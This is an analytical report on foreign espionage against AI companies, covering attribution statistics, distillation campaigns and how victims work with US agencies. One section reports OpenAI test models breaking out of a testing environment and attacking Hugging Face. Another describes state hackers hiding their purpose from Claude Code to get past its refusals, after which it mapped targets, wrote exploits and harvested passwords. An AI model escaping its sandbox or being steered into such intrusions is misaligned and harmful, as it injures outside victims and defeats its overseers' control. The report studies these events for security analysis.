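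The percentages also depend on who is left out. CrowdStrike excluded FAMOUS CHOLLIMA because its volume would have distorted the picture. That group alone accounted for 47 per cent of all state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector, in which a person works inside the victim's network instead of leaving the job to malware. Criminals, meanwhile, made up 65 per cent of all such operations, with or without a state. If the remaining 35 per cent were all state operations, and the 58.5 per cent applied to those that weren't FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's, a hundred hands-on intrusions would divide roughly like this:

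| Attackers | Intrusions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Criminals | 65 |
| FAMOUS CHOLLIMA | 16 |
| Groups linked to China | 11 |
| Other North Korean groups | 4 |
| Groups linked to Iran | 3 |
| Groups linked to Russia | 1 |

This arithmetic is rough, because CrowdStrike may not count "targeted" and "hands-on" intrusions in the same way. There is also a decent argument for leaving out FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, since someone who wants to know which governments spy on technology companies may not care about people who mostly want a salary. But a security chief deciding whom to worry about day to day should probably use the table rather than the 58 per cent figure.

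The number of cases may also be small. The shares of 58.5, 22, 14.6 and 4.9 per cent match 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41. No smaller total fits, though larger ones such as 82 do. If the total was 41, two or three wrong attributions would move China's share by five to seven points.

In its summary, CrowdStrike infers from China's goal of technological self-sufficiency that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", which is a sensible guess about motives. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's intelligence work, went further and said that China's spying showed AI capabilities to be "the prize". The Washington Times (2026) then reported that Chinese hackers were increasing their attacks to steal advanced AI technology, but a share for a single year can't show an increase. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) cites a separate CrowdStrike finding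 that Chinese activity rose by 38 per cent in 2025, but that figure isn't specific to AI companies either.

Another figure was inflated when it was repeated. CrowdStrike says that MURKY PANDA sprayed common passwords at more than 340 organisations in many sectors, most of them American. The Washington Times, which quotes the company's report, describes them as more than 340 "U.S.-based entities". Neither account includes the number of passwords that worked.

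CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, so its wording calls for caution, but its data is still worth considering. The company watches the networks of many customers and would lose some credibility with them if it raised a false alarm. However, outsiders can't check most of its attributions, and the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed them as smears. The most relevant finding is probably that WARP PANDA repeatedly got into North American technology companies and kept its access. CrowdStrike hasn't named an AI developer among them.

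### Hugging Face and the attacker who wasn't a state

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials its services use. It said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company didn't know whose agent it was.

A company in that position might easily have suspected a foreign intelligence service. The victim held AI models and data, and the attacker was persistent and technically able. Investigators use clues like these to identify a state.

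On 21 July OpenAI, another American company, said that two of its most capable models had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, so the public learned who was responsible eight days after it ended. Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the weekend of 11 July until OpenAI told Hugging Face. Paganini (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, writes that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI.

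The attribution took only twelve days, whereas American prosecutors took years to charge APT10's members. It was quick because OpenAI, which owned the attacking machines, went through its own records and admitted what it had found. Without that admission, Hugging Face would have had a list of actions and internet addresses, but perhaps no name. A less honest owner might have kept quiet and left people to guess.

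Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that the intruder was searching cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. That pointed away from ordinary thieves, but it did not show that a spy agency was responsible. The skill behind an attack used to narrow the list of suspects, because few people outside governments and serious criminal groups had it. Skill alone is much weaker evidence now that a company's test system can carry out an attack like this by mistake. Hugging Face was right to describe what it had seen without naming an attacker.

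### Little spying, or spying that stays hidden?

The public record would be thin whether foreign services have stolen little from AI companies so far or have stolen a lot without anyone noticing or saying so.

There are reasons to think that few such break-ins have happened. American prosecutors badly want cases of Chinese AI theft, but the one they described as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage has since lost its espionage counts. If they had a stronger case, they would presumably have brought it. AI companies have also published embarrassing incidents, such as contractors reaching Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic's risk report contained no evidence of a Chinese theft of its models. Foreign companies may not need to break in. In April 2026 a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation,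 which China denies.

The public record may not include every state break-in at an AI company. Prosecutions come years after the crimes, so a theft in 2025 might not lead to an indictment until 2030. Some governments would rather watch an intruder than reveal what they know. Companies also choose what to disclose, and OpenAI didn't make a 2023 breach public at the time.

States may have spied on AI companies without being detected, and the first evidence for this is how the companies describe their own defences. Anthropic and OpenAI were both reportedly at or just below RAND's security level 3, which isn't meant to stop an intelligence service. A successful state attack might well go unnoticed at that level, since even people with modest means have gone unnoticed for a while. Anthropic learned of its contractors' access from an outside tip after several weeks, and OpenAI heard about the 2024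 phishing from somebody else.

The attacks that become public are also a biased sample. Criminal groups named 572 technology companies on their extortion websites in the year CrowdStrike studied, because publicity pressures victims to pay, but spies gain nothing from publicity. Failed attacks, such as the attempt on OpenAI's staff, are easier to talk about than successful ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that a state has or hasn't stolen something important from an AI company. If such a theft would become public nine times out of ten, silence should cut the estimate from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it would become public only two times out of ten, silence should cut the estimate only to about 44 per cent. The disagreement is mostly about how often such thefts come to light. Two in ten seems closer to the truth for a service such as the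 MSS, against companies that admit they can't stop it, but that isn't evidence of any particular theft.

Another leak from a Chinese contractor would help settle whether states have broken into AI companies, especially if it listed an AI laboratory with a price next to it. The i-Soon indictment is weak evidence that they haven't, since the victims it lists are mostly critics, news organisations and government bodies. But it covers hacking only up to 2023, when leading AI companies had just become obvious targets. A Chinese model whose weights closely matched an American company's would be strong evidence of theft, although an intelligence service that used a stolen model only internally would never publish it.

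It would be reassuring if independent investigators with full access went through several years of an AI company's logs and found only failed attempts to break in, especially if the logs were complete and the company's monitoring could catch a skilled intruder. Reports of repeated failed attacks from companies at level 4 would also be better evidence of safety than silence from companies at level 3.

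A sudden rise in reported break-ins would be hard to interpret, because companies that improve their monitoring also find intruders who were already there. Stolen training methods may never show up in this evidence, because a rival can claim its own engineers developed them, and companies do sometimes develop the same methods independently.

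## Do attacks made through an AI company's public service count as state espionage?

Foreign hackers can use an AI company's product to attack others without breaking into the company. They sign up as customers, usually under false names. A rival company can also sign up, collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Hackers who use an AI tool to steal another organisation's secrets for a government are spying, even though the AI company only supplied the tool. Distillation is harder to classify because the AI company sells the answers that the rival collects.

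### Claude Code and the thirty targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. It concluded "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to spy, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group tried to get into about thirty organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The announcement doesn't name the targets.

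The hackers chose the targets and built a program that gave Claude Code its tasks and collected the results. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the hackers hid the purpose of the tasks from it. Claude Code then examined each target's systems, picked out the most valuable databases and wrote code to exploit the flaws it found. It also collected passwords, and the program used them to copy private data, which it sorted by intelligence value. In the last phase Claude Code wrote up the stolen passwords and the systems it had examined, to help plan the next stage.

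Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. But the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic measured the work. If it counted actions, a program that sends several requests a second will always seem to have done nearly everything. And if a "campaign" means the attack on one target, four to six decisions for each of thirty targets come to between 120 and 180, which is a fair amount of supervision. (Anthropic also had to correct the announcement a day later. It had claimed thousands of requests per second, when the true figure was thousands of requests, often several per second.)

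Claude Code sometimes invented passwords or reported extracting secrets that were already public. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic volunteered this weakness even though it made the story less dramatic.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities it didn't name. Unlike the victims, Anthropic could see the requests that the hackers had sent to Claude Code about all their targets.

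### Who were the hackers working for?

Anthropic's announcement gives the company's level of confidence but doesn't explain what connected the users to the Chinese government. It also doesn't list internet addresses or malicious files that other defenders could look for. Publishing such details can help hackers avoid detection, but without them outsiders have very little to check. By the standard applied to the break-ins at technology companies, the link to China is "moderate" at best.

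"State-sponsored" is also a broad term that could describe MSS officers or a contractor hired by a provincial bureau. The list of targets would fit either, as well as a company like i-Soon working on speculation. So the campaign could belong anywhere from the third rung of the ladder of state involvement, "contracted", to the fifth, "carried out by officers".

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, gives much more detail about a Russian operation. Anthropic named the hackers' malware, listed traces that defenders can search for, and published one operator's online handle. It also said that its attribution agreed with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian hacking group. The hackers targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest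 of Europe. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Other security companies can compare these details with what they have seen themselves, and the choice of victims suggests a link to Russia's war in Ukraine.

The same investigation supports the lesson of the Hugging Face break-in that an attacker's skill is now weak evidence of who the attacker is. Anthropic found that the methods it had described in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it looked at, from state services to lone individuals. The account used in an attack may also mislead investigators. In one case, criminals stole a company's AI access key from one of its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The same caution applies to the reports from December 2026 that suspected Chinese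 hackers had used AI against American government agencies.

### Propaganda teams in ChatGPT

OpenAI has found Chinese operators who wanted help with propaganda rather than hacking. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Both probably originated in the People's Republic of China (PRC), and their users wrote prompts in Chinese and hid their location with VPNs.

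OpenAI called one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users generated comments and pictures claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills, and fake accounts posted them on X. The users also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. They asked ChatGPT to draft and polish their work reports too, so OpenAI could read their goals and how they planned to keep Facebook from noticing them. OpenAI judged that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments, which would put the work on the third rung, "contracted".

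Users in the other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for cartoons and comments criticising American trade policy, and for a design for software that would watch what "key persons" posted online. ChatGPT answered the software request with about 500 words of general advice on storing data and gave no ideas for collecting it. Some of the users' vocabulary was typical of China's police system, which would suggest the Ministry of Public Security more than the MSS, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they belonged to.

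None of this is espionage in the usual sense, though software for watching critics comes close. The posts had almost no effect, since most drew little or no visible response. OpenAI also has a stake in the argument over data centres, because it needs them. It acknowledges that the operators used worries people already had, and a Chinese campaign about electricity prices doesn't show that those worries are mistaken.

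### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a "teacher" model, stores the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. In training, the student's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher chose. If that probability is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the penalty falls to about 0.2. Lowering the penalty over millions of answers makes the student write more and more like the teacher.

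A developer that distils its own model can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible token. An outside customer usually receives only the finished text, so its student learns less from each answer. Some distillers make up for this by requesting more than answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. A student trained on such texts can learn the method as well as the answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. The student can then try a task many times and learn from the grades, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

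A distiller gets only an imitation of the model that a thief would get by copying the weights. The distiller also needs a reasonably good model to start with and the chips to train it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions on the companies involved, but concedes that outsiders cannot easily tell how much a model has gained from distillation.

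Distillation is also an ordinary technique. AI developers regularly use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

### What Anthropic counted

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What tied the accounts to it, according to Anthropic |
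|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, image understanding | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

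DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, and MiniMax for almost four fifths. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic described its evidence more fully here than it had for the hacking campaign in 2025, though it didn't publish the records. The evidence implicates companies and their employees but no government office. The closest thing to evidence of a political motive is that DeepSeek's accounts had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. A Chinese company has to do that anyway to stay in business, so it's weak evidence that DeepSeek was working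 for the state.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

In a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but if the traffic was spread evenly, each account sent only about 26, which a busy programmer could easily do. Checking accounts one by one would therefore miss the campaign, so the provider has to find patterns across thousands of them.

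Uren also describes the market behind these accounts, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian. Proxies called "transfer stations" sell American AI services to people in China, sometimes for 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. The stations keep prices down partly by selling records of their customers' conversations to companies that make AI models. A Chinese company can therefore distil Claude without querying it, using training data that may include students' requests for help with essays.

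"Campaign" is a slightly misleading word for part of this activity, because some of Claude's answers probably reach Chinese developers as a by-product of ordinary people getting round a ban. Anthropic's evidence about particular researchers and senior staff, however, points to deliberate collection by the companies it named.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation. Lawfare quotes it as blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China". That wording gives the entities' location but doesn't identify who is behind them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", which implies government support. The Washington Examiner's headline, *China is conducting industrial-scale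 espionage to steal US AI technology*, went further and attributed the espionage to China itself.

Kratsios promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop good defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had promised to explore measures without taking any. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

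The fullest official accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models. According to the advisory, the companies spread requests over many accounts and suppliers, remove identifying details, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

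The agencies wrote much less about the Chinese government. They wrote in their summary that the six companies took the data "likely with Chinese government awareness", and in the section on attribution that the Chinese AI industry turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither phrase describes an official ordering, paying for or helping with any of this.

The ladder of state involvement starts at "tolerated", so a government's awareness alone doesn't put it on the ladder. If the agencies are right, distillation probably counts as tolerated, but the fit is poor because the ladder deals with hacking. It also isn't obvious that breaking an American company's terms of use is an offence in China that officials are choosing to ignore.

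Chinese officials could also have become aware of the allegation just by following the news, since Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies more than six months before the advisory. Readers learn something new from the phrase only if the Chinese government knew about the distillation earlier or in more detail than the public did, and the agencies don't claim either.

The FBI and NSA were more definite a month earlier, when their advisory on the hacking group QTFY named two MSS units that did business with the company behind it. Their caution about distillation suggests that they had no comparable link, or none they were willing to publish.

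Reporters interpreted the agencies' wording differently. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that being aware of the activity isn't the same as directing it, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the awareness an inference, not a documented finding. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* said leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but didn't direct it. That would be the second rung, "encouraged", which is a stronger claim than the agencies' phrase supports. Defense One's headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, doesn't mention the companies.

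The advisory also contains a date that can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, and used "mid-2025" loosely. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek of distilling older models, but it suggests that the agencies compiled the long lists less carefully than their detail implies.

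### Theft, or a broken contract?

The case for calling distillation theft starts with the companies' use of false accounts to get a service they knew Anthropic wouldn't sell them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities* reports that Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security said this essentially steals Anthropic's intellectual property, computing power and effort. The argument is strongest for hidden reasoning, the steps a model goes through before it answers. Providers restrict access to these steps, so a distiller who tricks the model into writing them out is taking something the provider doesn't sell.

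Some would call these attacks espionage because a foreign military or intelligence service may end up with the results. Just Security cites dozens of contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models, and American officials have said that DeepSeek willingly supports China's military and intelligence work. Anthropic says a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so a military or intelligence service could use it for cyberattacks or mass surveillance.

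These are serious reasons to worry about distillation, but they don't show that a state carried it out. An army that buys a product isn't responsible for how the manufacturer made it. The American military uses Claude, but that doesn't make Anthropic's training methods a government operation.

On the other side, the companies mostly took the same text replies any customer gets. They or their suppliers usually paid something for them, though often through shared subscriptions or free trial credits. They had an obvious commercial motive, since distillation saves time and money. Some of what the agencies complain about isn't distillation. MiniMax, for example, used Claude Code to write and check its own software, much as Anthropic's permitted customers do.

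American AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain about copying. They trained their models on text from the internet, often in ways that may have broken the terms of the websites they copied, and authors and publishers are suing them. Elon Musk, whose own company makes Grok, responded to the February disclosure by accusing Anthropic of "stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that American courts can deal with American companies, that those companies' copying did not involve tens of thousands of fake accounts, and that the government has its own security interest whatever the companies have done. These arguments work as a defence of sanctions, but they do less to show that copying from Claude is theft while copying from a newspaper is not.

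American law doesn't settle the question either. The espionage case against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, failed over whether he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" wouldn't establish that knowledge or intent, because it describes what the government knew about the companies.

Prosecutors would also have to show that a trade secret was stolen. Whether a large collection of a model's answers counts as a trade secret is a new legal question, according to Just Security, which considers the law against unauthorised computer access a more direct fit because the attackers used false accounts. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress for new laws against deliberate distillation that breaks terms of service. His request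 suggests that existing laws don't clearly cover it.

On the public evidence, distillation looks like fraud by commercial rivals, and their government probably tolerates it. Evidence that an official had asked for a particular capability, or that the MSS had received the collected answers, could change that assessment. The American government hasn't treated distillation as spying in practice. Uren writes that, according to a Reuters report in June, the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

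The espionage label also matters to ordinary customers, because secretly misleading a foreign spy is easier to justify than misleading a customer who may have broken a contract. The agencies advise AI companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. Warning signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A legitimate business with a lot of automated work might do both. The Next Web points out that customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

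### Does lobbying spoil the evidence?

Anthropic published its February figures together with an argument for export controls on advanced chips. It wrote that China's fast progress leads people to think the controls have failed, but that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so Anthropic concludes that this distillation strengthens the case for the controls.

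That reasoning makes it hard for any outcome to count against the controls, since Chinese companies falling behind would show that the controls work, and catching up would show that the companies copied. To support it, Anthropic would have to show how much Claude's answers improved the Chinese models, but its figures only count the answers. A researcher with Anthropic's permission could train two copies of a small model, one on Claude's answers and the other on the same amount of ordinary data, and compare the results. This would give a rough idea of what distillation can do, though not of what MiniMax gained from it.

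Lobbying is a weaker reason to doubt the counts themselves. Anthropic has the records of its own accounts, and it repeated this kind of claim in a letter to lawmakers, where a false number could seriously harm the company. It also had to admit that millions of requests got past its defences. The admission may not have hurt it much, because rivals' efforts to copy its model make the model look very good.

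Other companies have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its restrictions, and Google has described attempts on Gemini. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. These accounts support one another to some extent, but OpenAI and Google compete with the Chinese companies too, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

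The three agencies are a better check, but not a fully independent one. Their advisory refers to company disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and repeats that MiniMax switched models within 24 hours, so the advisory and Anthropic's post count as one source for those facts. The agencies added much that Anthropic hadn't published, including the claims about StepFun and Z.AI, but they don't make clear how much of it came from their own intelligence and how much from the companies.

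The NSA is well placed to find out whether Chinese officials asked for any of these attacks, but Anthropic is not. In February, Anthropic did not claim that they had. It said some foreign laboratories are "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", which could describe almost any company in China.

The Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. They should know more than anyone else about what went into their models, but they may not know everything, because some transfer stations charge for a leading American model and pass the questions to a cheaper one. A Chinese developer that bought their records may have paid for Claude's answers and received another model's.

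## Why does an attacked company call the NSA, the FBI or DHS?

An AI company can ban customers who distil its model, but it has much less power over an intruder who steals its files and stores them on someone else's server. Companies in that position often call the government. The best-known case is Google's, in which the government went to court to avoid saying whether the NSA had been in contact with the company.

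### Google and the NSA

In mid-December 2009 Google detected a skilled attack on its corporate network that came from China. Security researchers later named the campaign Operation Aurora. Google described the attack in a public statement on 12 January 2010 (copied to a mailing list in Cameron, 2010, *Google's new approach to China*). It said the hackers had stolen intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google did not specify the intellectual property, but the New York Times later reported that it included software from the system that checks users' passwords.

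Google also thought that the hackers had wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had mostly failed. During the investigation, it found that outsiders had separately been getting into the accounts of dozens of activists in the United States, China and Europe on a routine basis. In Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), an update from March, the company blamed this on phishing or on malware on the activists' own computers, not on a breach of Google.

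The January statement said Google was working with "the relevant U.S. authorities". On 4 February the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post reported that Google had contacted the NSA immediately after the attack, and there was news of a cooperation agreement between the two. The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, asked the NSA for its records of any agreement with Google and any messages about Gmail's encryption. Until the attack, Google had let users encrypt their connection to Gmail but hadn't switched encryption on for everyone. EPIC had complained to a regulator about this in March 2009, and it wanted to know whether the NSA had played a part in the decision.

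The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any such records, a reply that lawyers call a Glomar response. EPIC sued in September 2010, lost in July 2011 and lost its appeal in May 2012.

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, Brown (2012) explained for the appeals court why the NSA could refuse to say whether it had talked to Google about the attack. A 1959 law protects information about any NSA activity, and the agency doesn't have to show that releasing a particular document would do harm. The government runs on commercial software, so the NSA looks for weaknesses in it. Admitting that it had talked to Google might reveal whether it had considered the attack a threat to the government's own systems. Newspaper reports made no difference, because only the agency can give up its secrecy. The judge added that companies might hesitate to contact the NSA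 if their approaches could become public.

There is therefore still no official confirmation that Google and the NSA signed an agreement. The ruling made the NSA a more attractive agency to call, since a company can be fairly confident that nobody will obtain a record of the conversation from the NSA's files. It also suggests that the NSA would want to respond because a vulnerability in Google's software may also be a vulnerability in a government department's systems.

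### What the agencies can see

An attacked company sees little beyond its own network, while an intelligence service that intercepts foreign communications may see the attacker's servers, the other victims and perhaps the people giving the orders.

The August 2026 advisory on QTFY, the Nanjing hacking group, contains information that no victim could have learned from its own records. The agencies knew which servers distributed the group's scanning tasks and which collected the results. They also knew that the group had changed its internet domains by December 2025, and that its scanning system, QScan, had processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024.

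In August 2020 a victim wrote to a Gmail address that the group used, to complain about an attack on a healthcare organisation. "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong," the message read. The FBI included it in its timeline six years later. The agencies don't explain how they obtained it. Investigators would ordinarily serve a warrant on the email provider, which no private victim could do.

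Sometimes the government knows about a break-in before the victim does. Department of Justice guidelines (2023) cover companies that learn of an attack only because an agency alerted them. But an agency may hold back what it knows to protect its source, and its public warnings can come late. QTFY was active from 2018, but the public warning came in August 2026, more than two years after the group had taken data from over 300 organisations. Some of them may have been warned privately before then, but outsiders can't check.

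### Why the victim can't do it alone

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorisation, with no exception for people chasing a thief. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to monitor their own networks and use defensive measures there (Mondaq, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*). It doesn't authorise them to break into or damage other people's machines. So a company that traces its stolen files to a rented server in Ohio can't legally log in and delete them, even if it has found the thief's password, but the FBI can get a warrant and take the server.

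The ban on counter-attacks is sensible because a victim may hit the wrong target, though some security people find it maddening. QTFY hid behind hacked household devices, so a victim who struck back at the address in its logs might well have hit somebody's home router. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an even stronger example. The attackers were OpenAI's test agents, so a counter-attack would have been one American company hacking another because of a mistake.

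### Cleaning up strangers' computers

With a judge's approval, the government can also remove malware from many private computers at once, as the FBI did in April 2021 with web shells that hackers had left on Microsoft Exchange servers. Agents copied each web shell as evidence, then sent a command through it that made the server delete the web shell. They didn't repair the flaws in Exchange or look for other malicious programs, so intruders could have returned within days to a server whose owner did nothing afterwards.

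In January 2025 the Justice Department announced a similar operation against PlugX, a program that lets hackers control a computer remotely. Prosecutors said that the Chinese government had paid a group called Mustang Panda to develop this version. If so, it would count as "contracted", the third rung of the ladder of state involvement. French police had gained access to a server that controlled infected machines. The FBI used PlugX's built-in command to delete itself on more than 4,200 computers in the United States, most of whose owners had probably never heard of the program.

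Both operations worked because the same program was running on a large number of machines and accepted commands from anyone who knew how to send them. The method therefore works very well against mass infections but does almost nothing against a spy who entered a single AI company with an employee's password. An AI company still benefits indirectly, because hackers lose some of the machines they could have used to hide their tracks.

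### Charges, sanctions and warnings

Prosecutors can use a company's logs to bring criminal charges. The process is slow, and an arrest depends on the suspect travelling, as Xu Zewei did when he flew to Milan, or on somebody informing on him, which the $10 million reward for his co-defendant is meant to encourage. Sanctions don't require an arrest. They freeze the target's assets in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with him, but this has little effect on a hacker in Tianjin with no American bank account.

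Charges probably matter more against insiders. Linwei Ding lived in California, so the FBI could search his home and arrest him. His short sentence may not deter someone who expects to earn millions from a stolen chip design, but a conviction for stealing trade secrets also ends a person's career at most laboratories.

Calling the FBI can also help a company avoid having to accuse the MSS and defend the claim alone, which is especially useful if it has staff or customers in China. If the FBI makes the accusation, the company can point to the FBI.

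Reports also help other targets. In 2010 Google notified other companies that it thought the hackers had attacked. CISA exists partly to do this on a larger scale. On 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed reporting form (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Companies use the form to report whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and to describe the intruder's behaviour in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. If two companies describe the same method in the same words, CISA's analysts are more likely to notice that both attacks belong to one campaign. A company that reports early also helps its competitors, which may be one reason some wait.

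The agencies' September 2026 advisory on distillation also recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers pool what they know about suspicious accounts, as AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports.

### What the law required in early December 2026

Some companies call because they must, and others because the law protects them when they do.

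| Rule | Whom it covers | What it does | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing act of 2015 | Any company that shares voluntarily | Protects those who share technical details of threats | In force, due to expire on 11 December |
| Incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure | Perhaps 316,000 organisations | Requires a report to CISA within 72 hours | Not in force |
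| Stock-exchange disclosure rule | Listed companies | Requires a public filing within four business days | In force |
| Defence contract rules | Contractors with security clearances | Require a report to the Department of War, the former Defense Department, within 72 hours | In force |

The 2015 act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a hostile server, and the measures that defenders use against them. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, outsiders can't obtain the shared material through public-records requests, the company faces less risk of a lawsuit for sharing it, and the company doesn't lose legal privilege over it. A company that tells CISA about a threat thus gets some of the secrecy that the NSA won against EPIC. The act doesn't cover everything an executive might tell the government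 on the phone.

Congress gave the act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. It has since extended the act for short periods, first to 30 January 2026, then to 30 September and then to 11 December. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* ("CISA 2015" means the act, not the agency) notes that the renewal President Trump signed on 3 February applied retroactively to the original expiry. That did not help security teams that had to decide during the lapse whether to send a file, when companies could still share information but without the act's protections.

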